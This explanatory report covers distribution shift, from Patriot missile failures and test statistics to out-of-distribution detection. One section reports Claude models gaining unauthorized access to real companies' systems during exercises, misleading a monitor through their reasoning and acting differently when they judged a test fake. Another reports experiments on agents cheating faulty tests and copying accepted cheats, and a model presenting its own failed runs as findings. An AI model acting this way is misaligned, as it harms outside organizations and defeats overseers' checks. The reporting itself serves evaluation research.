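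When Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then examined only a limited region, called the range gate, around that point. If the radar found the object inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The computer filtered out anything outside the gate.

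The computer counted time since startup in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and had to convert this to seconds for the prediction. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. It begins 0.000110011001100 and repeats forever, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. GAO does not give the size of the resulting error for a single tenth of a second, but its figures match a shortfall of about 0.0000000954 seconds, which is what remains after cutting the binary number off at 23 places. The error grows with each tenth of a second:

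clock error = 0.0000000954 × number of tenths of a second since startup.

After 100 hours there have been 3.6 million of them, so the error is about 0.343 seconds. It moves the gate by

shift = target speed × clock error.

GAO's figures for a Scud are as follows.

| Hours since startup | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
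| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours. GAO's table implies a target speed of about 2,000 meters per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour GAO gives for a Scud elsewhere. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 meters, still four times the limit for tracking.

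GAO's explanation is incomplete. The prediction depends on the time between two moments, so if the computer had made the same conversion error for both, the errors would have almost entirely canceled out. Some part of the program must have handled time differently.

The fault hardly mattered under the original design conditions. With an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles per hour and a computer that had been on for four hours, the gate would have shifted by about 9 meters. At Dhahran the target was 2.5 times as fast and the computer had been running at least 25 times as long, and the two effects multiply. A test with only a faster target or only a longer running time might have missed the problem. The gate would have shifted by about 7 meters for a Scud in the first hour, and by less than 50 meters for a slow aircraft after 20 hours.

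The Army had a warning two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had refused to do because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. On February 11 the Israeli data reached the Army office responsible for Patriot. They showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Since the shift grows steadily with time, a simple proportion gives the limit:

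8 hours × 50 / 20 = 20 hours.

Nobody in the Army used the data to work this out. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews didn't run their computers for eight hours or more. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on wartime transport.

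Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so the message could have protected the barracks, even without the new software, if it had included an instruction to restart every few hours. The officials were wrong about how soldiers were using the system, and they could have corrected this by asking them.

The Army ran an endurance test after the attack, and the 2006 operational test included a period of sustained operations. This problem was easier to fix than the misclassified tracks because it had one known cause, which a small software change removed.

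### How many clean tests are enough

Testing the right conditions still may not reveal a rare fault. Suppose each pass by a friendly aircraft has a chance p of causing a false engagement, and that the passes are independent. The chance of n passes without a false engagement is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest value of p that the test can't rule out with 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

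p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well once n is larger than about 30.

| Tests in a row without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 61,500 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 |

Patriot hit all five of its targets in the 2017 flight tests, but five hits are too few to confidently rule out a miss rate of almost half.

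Patriot's rate of false engagements in 2003 was about 1 in 20,500 flights. To show that a new version was no worse, the Army would need about 61,500 test passes without a false engagement, 1.5 times the 41,000 flights in the war. At 100 passes a day, that would take 20 months. A single false engagement would raise the requirement to about 97,000 passes. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 615,000 clean passes. The same calculation applies to testing AI agents, though their runs cost far less than flights.

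The passes must also be independent and resemble real use. If one jet flies the same route past the same battery 61,500 times, the result is weak evidence about other jets or routes. The calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for the mix of situations tested, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold under distribution shift.

Testers need fewer passes if they concentrate on dangerous cases. In the invented figures used earlier for the Tornado, 1 flight in 100 gave no IFF reply, and Patriot labeled 1 in 200 of those aircraft a missile. If every test aircraft turns its transponder off, about 600 passes without a false missile label are enough to show that the second rate is below 1 in 200. Testers can use exercises to estimate how often replies are missing. But this works only when testers already know which condition is dangerous. Switching off transponders would not have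 revealed the false tracks in Kuwait if, as Hawley later wrote, they came from electromagnetic interference.

### What a simulation can't show

Simulation is the obvious way to get tens of thousands of passes, and it can create situations too crowded or too dangerous to fly. DOT&E's director said a simulator made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible, because it could present dense threats that testers could not arrange in the open air. More recently, DOT&E has warned that modern weapons need far more airspace than the test ranges have.

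The Patriot simulators fed artificial aircraft targets to a real battery, with its real computer and crew. A second simulator allowed the Army to show a battalion the combined picture from two batteries for the first time, in the 2009–10 operational test.

But more runs can't correct a wrong model. The error in a simulated failure rate has two parts:

|true rate − estimated rate| ≤ |true rate − simulator's rate| + |simulator's rate − estimated rate|.

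A million runs can give testers a very close estimate of the error rate a simulator would show after endless runs, but they don't make the simulator more realistic. Patriot's simulators lacked IFF, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks in Kuwait, so neither could have measured how often those problems led to a shootdown. Any simulation of the Thule radar would probably have left out the Moon, since the engineers had not thought of it as a target.

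Live tests are therefore still needed to check the simulation, which is why DOT&E kept asking for the flight against an anti-radiation missile target. In 2025 DOT&E also had too little data to judge whether the Army's new Patriot radar would survive an attack by anti-radiation missiles.

### American testing since 2025

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives current advice for systems that act physically without continuous human control, whether they use machine learning or complex programmed rules. It warns that requirements for these systems are often too vague to test, that "black box" components may behave unpredictably in untested scenarios, and that measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are still immature. It also says responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designers, developers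 and testers when no operator is in control.

Several of the recommended methods would help with untested conditions. Automated searches can look for unusual cases and the limits at which a system starts to fail, while adversarial testers try to make it fail. Continued testing after the military accepts a system could catch changes in use like the one at Dhahran.

The advice is less useful for the other weaknesses in the Patriot record. The guidebook excludes automated tasks in systems that people operate, as well as aids for human decisions. This seems to leave out a Patriot crew deciding whether to accept the computer's label, although the same battery in automatic mode does much of what the guidebook describes. The guidebook is also not a directive, so no one is required by it to fix a fault that testers have found.

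In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for the Pentagon's binding test policies, such as involving testers when programs plan their acquisition strategy and getting continual feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five.

DOT&E, the office that is supposed to check operational tests independently, has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of those removed had finished testing or ended. The reorganization abolished two directorates, one for missile defense and one for emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The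 remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, some outside their expertise.

Hegseth said a review had found redundant and nonessential work, and his memo projected savings of $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a new American missile defense, had helped trigger the cuts. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify any weapon that had already reached troops with such shortfalls.

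Even with a full staff, DOT&E could not get Patriot's problems fixed, and it repeated some of its recommendations for more than a decade. A smaller office will probably find fewer problems as well. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI is also short of people, with three of its ten authorized posts filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

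The public can also see less of what testers find. By July 31, 2026, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), a critic of the cuts. The reports had disclosed that Patriot engaged the wrong targets in tests after the 2003 accidents, and that the Army still had not tested it in crowded airspace.

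## How do learned agents fail when use differs from testing?

Engineers could list the data Patriot's computer had about an aircraft: its speed, height, path and IFF replies. Nobody can write such a list for a learned agent, meaning an AI agent trained on data. Companies test these agents on fixed tasks, but customers then use them for whatever work they need done.

Researchers measured distribution shift in learned systems before there were agents, using image and text benchmarks. For example, ImageNet-C (2019) distorts photographs, and WILDS (2021) includes scans from hospitals absent from the training data. But the models tested on these benchmarks gave one answer to each input, and that answer did not affect the next input.

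### Why an agent's tested conditions are hard to state

An agent may read emails, web pages, error messages, code and notes from other agents. Testers can try only a sample of these inputs, and they have no agreed way to measure how much a new document differs from the ones they tried.

An agent's own actions also change what it sees next. If h stands for everything the agent has seen and done so far, the probability of a whole run is

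P(run) = P(task) × the product, over all steps, of P(action given h) × P(result given h and the action).

The agent determines the P(action given h) terms, and its surroundings determine the rest. A new version of an agent can therefore meet a different mix of situations in the same test environment. Long runs make this worse, because an early choice affects everything that follows. A test that stops after 100 actions is therefore weak evidence about how the agent will behave at its 1,500th action.

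Test scores also depend on the agent's tools. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the benchmark's standard harness (the set of tools through which a model works) and 99.9 percent with a particularly powerful one. A customer who connects the model to a third set of tools can't rely on either score.

Outsiders can't inspect most training data, so they can't tell whether a test task is new to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare training a model for a benchmark to teaching a high school student to the SAT. Even after searching its own training records, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could not identify a single cause of the failures described next.

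### Real systems that models took for an exercise

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. It found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment examines the first three incidents closely and the fourth more briefly.

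All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company. These exercises are a standard test of hacking ability in which the model must find information hidden on a fictional target's machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. None of the prompts listed which systems the models were allowed to touch.

| Model | What its written reasoning assumed | What stopped it when Anthropic replayed the run |
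|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet |
| Internal research model | It was inside a sealed replica of the internet | A statement, inserted into its own reasoning, that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company was taking part in the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access |
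| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines it could reach belonged to the exercise | Anthropic did not replay this run |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the results from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79 percent of them. During the run, the model had clearly recognized a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. It attributed 72 percent of the results to the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest. The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original had to raise the question itself. But that difference can't explain the results that the original explicitly attributed to the simulation.

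As the run went on, the model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic tested this by pausing the transcript at many points and asking the model about it. Around action 70, shortly after the model had settled on its plan, as many as 88 percent of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and later to close to zero. It then jumped to about 40 percent when the software condensed the record of earlier steps to save space, for the second time in the run. The outside world had not changed at that moment, which suggests that the model's accumulated record of its own work had been contributing to the error.

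The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly decided that it was a replica. Some of its evidence did support that conclusion, such as replies that seemed too fast to have crossed a real network. But in its reasoning, the model counted only 31 percent of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy counted 66 percent. The model repeated the mistake in 75 percent of replays.

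Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission, because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. When Anthropic added a record proving that the business had existed for years, the model still engaged with the company's system in 67 percent of replays, compared with 69 percent before. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent.

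The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to quit, but another configuration error had disabled the quit command. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it kept looking for ways to complete the task.

### What had shifted

The prompts specified a design condition in advance, that the models would have no internet access, but during the runs they did. That meets two parts of the test for blaming distribution shift. The remaining part is whether the error would have been rarer under the design conditions, which is doubtful. In a properly sealed exercise, the models might have issued the same commands without harming anyone. This looks like concept shift, because a server's reply looked much as it would in a good simulation but now came from a real business.

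Anthropic suggests that training made the mistake more likely. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean toward assuming that it is in one. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a real system after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence given real) / P(evidence given simulated).

If 999 out of 1,000 training environments were simulations, evidence 100 times more likely on the real internet would still leave the odds that an environment was real at only about 1 to 10. These numbers are invented, and the explanation can't be complete, because separate copies of Mythos 5 with the same training still recognized most of the evidence. However, those copies had not read a prompt saying they had no internet access or spent hours acting on that claim.

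The models' stated belief that the targets were simulated also may not have mattered much. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because of this belief. It withdrew that description in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about themselves. By then it had studied the models' reasoning more closely, examined their internal activity and replayed edited transcripts. In one experiment, it added stronger signs of a real system to the Mythos 5 transcript just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing a task, as well as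 to the configuration error. That seems right for Mythos 5, but the internal model's behavior depended much more on whether it thought the target was real.

Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. A reminder to stay within the permitted systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. A short test of whether an agent obeys such an instruction would miss this decline.

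Mythos 5's reasoning also misled the AI model that Anthropic uses to check transcripts for dangerous behavior. That model flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed. Similarly, a second person checking the Tornado's missile label on the same screen would have seen the same misleading information.

### How often it happened

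The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, but the first search missed the fourth incident, and many of the runs it counted may never have had a working connection. The average also doesn't show how much the models' behavior depended on the situation. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that had no solution inside the permitted systems and used an automated tester to try to provoke bad behavior. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent of runs, respectively.

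Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had both an impossible task and conflicting signs of whether it was real. It does not know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use, so neither 1 in 23,500 nor 82 percent is a forecast. In one respect the tests were more dangerous than normal use, because the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products. Anthropic ran its standard anti-hacking filters on the first three transcripts and found that the filters would have stopped all three.

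Meta and Google have confirmed similar accidents, in which their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September. But METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, initially scanned its own tests and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### When a model can recognize the test

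Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its belief about, whether somebody is testing it. A model with this ability can respond to the test as one more condition. Suppose it treats a share t of test runs and a share u of real runs as tests. Let a be its rate of harmful behavior when it thinks it is in a test, and b the rate when it thinks the situation is real. Then

harm rate in tests − harm rate in use = (t − u) · (a − b).

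A test is a good guide to real use if the model can't tell the two apart, or if it can but acts the same in both. The usual worry is that a model behaves well when it suspects a test and worse in real use. Anthropic warns that more capable models may do this.

Its 2026 measurements mostly suggest the opposite. In every simulated exercise where a model did severe harm, it had concluded that something was fake. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the machines were real but took the people for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after calling the environment simulated. For these models, a seems to be larger than b, and a recognizable test may make them look worse than they would be in use.

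That is reassuring only if models can distinguish real use from testing, and in the incidents they often didn't. If u is as high as t, the difference is zero and the bad rate in real use is the same as in the test. The strength of the evidence that b is low also depends on how many runs a model classified as real. If there were 30, finding no harm in any of them would still be compatible with a rate of about 10 percent.

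A model might also decide what to do first and call the environment fake afterward. Anthropic tested this with the internal research model by inserting sentences into its reasoning at the point where it had recognized a real company and stopped. Without an insertion, the model stopped in 5.5 percent of replays. It always stopped after a sentence saying the situation was real, and never after one saying it was simulated. For that model, the belief about whether the situation is real seems to influence the decision to stop. But the inserted sentence may have worked partly as an instruction, and milder evidence had not changed Mythos 5's behavior.

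All of these measurements depend on knowing what a model believes, and its written reasoning is uncertain evidence of that. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 percent of its answers normally and in 27 percent when Anthropic told it that the answer was private. Anthropic also used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in English. At 19 percent of the actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

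Recognizable tests can still be useful. Mythos 5 was responsible for the worst of the incidents, and it also did worst in the simulated hacking exercise, where the next-worst model did severe harm in 39 percent of runs. The results agree partly because Anthropic modeled the exercise on the incidents. However, in a related test of whether models would try to get past the limits of their test environment, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Mythos 5.

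A simulation of a separate incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, gives better evidence. Anthropic tested eight released Claude models in it, and none carried out the attack. A version that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating carried it out in 38 percent of runs. Even if the models knew the scenario was artificial, the simulation still distinguished the badly trained model from the others.

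### Agents that cheat in company

Companies often run agents in teams, where they read each other's work, but usually test them one at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on what happens when agents that rarely cheat alone see others cheat.

The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the automated tests of their code was faulty and rejected correct solutions. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test. In the team versions, agents could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

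| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| An empty record and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |

The agents' training and the rule against cheating stayed the same, and only the surrounding text changed. A test of single agents would miss this input shift. Cheating didn't always depend on teammates. In the first round of one team experiment, 33 percent of agents cheated before anyone had submitted anything, and Vaid traced this to the one sentence about acceptance. When he removed it, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

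Vaid's preferred explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the agents saw the same code. But 68 percent is still high, which fits the simpler explanation that correct code kept failing while agents could see code in the record that had passed. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 without it. Knowing a method therefore makes cheating more likely, but it accounts for only part of the effect.

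If a share s of the agents in a team has seen an accepted cheat, the table implies that about

0.94 · s + 0.04 · (1 − s)

of them will cheat, or 49 percent when s is one half. Each new cheat that the system accepts can raise s further, so the agents change the conditions for one another. Vaid observed some spread even without acceptance labels, in networks of 256 agents where each saw the work of six neighbors. He planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after its cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

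The effect of seeing a cheat accepted also depends on the model. Seeing just one raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites research that found Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

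The effect lasted within a conversation. When agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate of cheating was 39 percent. As with Mythos 5, an agent's own history influenced its behavior, and condensing that history reduced the influence.

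Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. His agents could not pass honestly, and in at least two of Anthropic's incidents the model had lost access to its target. Both sets of results are therefore strongest as evidence about agents that cannot complete their tasks within the rules. They don't show how often deployed agents face such tasks.

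### Benchmark scores and real work

Agents can also fail less alarmingly, by doing a job worse than their scores suggest. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work. Graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. No model met the full standard on any task.

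A model can meet 82 percent of requirements on average and still finish no tasks. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each with a probability of 0.82, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14 percent of the time. With a probability of 0.65, it meets all ten about 1 percent of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but a client who needs all of them met will see a much bigger shortfall than the average suggests.

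An earlier round of the study, published in October, gives more detail on what the benchmarks had missed and covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that required judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In November, Hong again found that models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

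Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, so the mix of skills they measure differs from the mix a job requires. If mathematics and open-ended research count equally, a hypothetical model that scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in research ties with one that scores 75 in both. In a job that is four-fifths research, the first scores 66 and the second 75. Actual models have uneven profiles too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but three points behind on software engineering.

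Anyone who has a score for each field and knows what the job consists of can correct for this kind of input shift fairly easily by reweighting the scores. But reweighting can't help with skills that no benchmark measures, which may include noticing that one's own experiment has gone wrong.

The 17-point gap doesn't establish that Fable 5.2 is better at real work in general, because Epoch used a small number of tasks from a single organization. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they judged it poor at software engineering. Epoch's task selection also makes AI look somewhat less useful than it is. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

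Other tests built from real work report lower figures, partly because they count only complete successes.

| Test | Work | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Tasks from Epoch's own work | Average score against the employee standard | 82% (Fable 5.2) |
| Real-SWE | Ten tasks in companies' private code | Problems resolved | 38.8% (Fable 5.1) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects in design, video, data analysis and other fields | Projects at least as good as a paid professional's | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

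The code in Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) is not on the public internet, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But the company ran 80 attempts with each of eight combinations of model and harness, all on the same ten problems, so the results could be quite different with another ten.

The Remote Labor Index figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When the index first appeared, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional's standard. The gap is therefore closing quickly, though some of the improvement came from better harnesses rather than the models themselves.

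All of these are tests in which an evaluator picked the tasks and checked every result. Epoch's chart-making task comes closest to comparing testing with deployment, because Fable 5.1 passed and Epoch now uses AI for part of that work. A fuller comparison would need records of the jobs companies give to agents, including the mistakes that nobody noticed at the time.

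## Can a system recognize conditions it was not tested for?

The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems had seen signs that the systems were real but mostly discounted those signs. A separate check for unfamiliar conditions, called out-of-distribution detection, could in principle have paused the models or called in a person. *Out of Distribution Detection*, an article by Eric Heim and Cole Frank of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), argues for using such checks in defense work. In one example, a surveillance system trained to identify vehicles in the desert is moved to snowy mountains and starts mistaking civilian vehicles for military ones.

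Heim and Frank describe three approaches. Engineers can model what normal data look like, train a new model that can answer "I don't know", or add a check to a model they already have. The last approach is the most practical and includes most of the well-known methods.

### Scoring a single input

A neural-network classifier computes a number, called a logit, for each label it can give. A higher logit means a better match. The softmax formula turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

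p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)).

The simplest detector flags an input if the highest softmax probability the classifier gives any label is below some threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this method but warned that the probability is a misleading measure of confidence on its own. Softmax only compares the labels with one another, so if every label fits badly but one fits less badly than the rest, its probability can still be close to 1.

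An energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away:

E = −log(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)).

Energy is low when at least one label fits well, so the detector flags inputs with high energy. Suppose a classifier sorts tracks into aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. (The numbers are invented, and Patriot's fixed rules have no logits.)

| Track | Logits | Highest probability | Energy |
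|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8, 2, 1 | 99.7% | −8.0 |
| Unfamiliar | 3, −3, −4 | 99.7% | −3.0 |

All three logits are 5 lower for the unfamiliar track. Softmax cancels that difference, so no probability threshold can separate the two tracks, but an energy threshold of −5 can.

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compared the probability and energy scores on a classifier of small photographs. They set each threshold so that 95 percent of ordinary images passed. On average, 51 percent of images from six unrelated collections also passed the probability check, and 33 percent passed the energy check. Further training on examples of strange images cut the energy figure to 3 percent, but a battery's engineers may not have examples of the unfamiliar conditions it will face.

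A third method measures distance from the training data. Just before it computes the logits, the network reduces each input to a list of numbers called features, z. Let μ_c be the average features of the training examples with label c, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary, separately and together. The detector computes

d = the smallest value, over all labels c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

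and flags the input if d is large. With only one feature, d is the squared number of standard deviations from the nearest average, so an input three standard deviations away scores 9. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced this detector.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to this whole family of methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The scores measure whether the classifier is unsure or its features are unusual, not whether the input came from a new distribution. A network learns only the features it needs to distinguish its training labels. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance score rated a dog as stranger than a familiar image about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Larger models, ensembles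 and training on outliers did not remove the problem.

The check stopped two thirds of the strange photographs in the 2020 tests, so calling the approach "fundamentally flawed", as they do, seems too strong. But those tests don't show which strange inputs the check will miss next time.

### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction does, and it works with any model. It gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one:

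1. Collect n examples with known labels that the model did not see in training.
2. Score how badly the true label fits each example, for instance as 1 minus its probability.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, list every label whose score is no higher than q.

With 99 examples and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the proof that

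P(the list contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α.

If the list for a track contains both "aircraft" and "missile", a person should look at it before anyone fires.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the earlier examples and the new one would be equally likely in any order. This is a weaker assumption than independence, but *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that it still excludes many shifts that happen in practice. Suppose engineers calibrate with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, and the list contains the true label for 99 percent of the missiles and 91 percent of the aircraft. Coverage is then 95 percent, the guaranteed level. In a sky with thousands of aircraft for every missile, coverage falls to about 91 percent, even though neither kind of track has changed.

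Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across inputs. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the same coverage for every individual input unless it always lists every label. If 1 flight in 100 has a dead transponder, a 95 percent guarantee can still hold when the list is wrong for every one of those flights.

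### Inputs that don't look strange

The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would have found nothing unusual in that single track.

No cleverer score could have fixed this using the same data. For any detector,

share of strange cases flagged − share of ordinary cases flagged ≤ D,

where D is the total variation distance between the two kinds of data. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If D is 0.1 and the detector flags 5 percent of ordinary cases, it can catch at most 15 percent of the strange ones. The only way past this limit is more information, such as another unit's track history or a few more seconds of flight.

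Learning a good detector is harder still, because the designers don't have the strange data. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that learning one is impossible under several sets of conditions, but also found practical situations where those conditions don't hold and learning is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds that detection can be unlearnable even when the ordinary and strange data never overlap. In some other cases a detector can learn, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need. Heim and Frank, drawing on practice, similarly think it likely that no method will catch every unreliable prediction. They recommend detection as "a last line of defense" behind testing, monitors for known faults and a careful analysis of the conditions a model is meant for.

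### A running count

A base-rate shift shows up only in statistics over many tracks. One simple test for it is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running score S, starting at zero, and updates it after each observation x:

new S = the larger of 0 and S + log(P_shifted(x) / P_design(x)).

The score rises when an observation is more likely under the suspected shift than under the design conditions. The test raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score cannot fall below zero, because a long normal period would otherwise push it so low that a later alarm would be delayed.

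Suppose a battery's designers expected half of its tracks to be hostile, but the share may have fallen to 1 in 100. Each friendly track adds log(0.99 / 0.50) = 0.68 to the score, and each hostile one subtracts log(0.50 / 0.01) = 3.91. With a threshold of 5, eight friendly tracks in a row set off the alarm. If half the tracks really are hostile, such a run happens by chance about once in 500 tracks. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. With the same threshold, a fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 would take roughly 3,000 tracks.

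The calculation assumes that tracks are independent, but the tracks of jets returning in formation are not. It also requires someone to know, at least approximately, which tracks were hostile. Neither problem mattered much in 2003, because the coalition could get the number of friendly flights from its own schedules. Commanders could tell without a statistical test that friendly jets vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, but they still needed a reason to change how the batteries fired.

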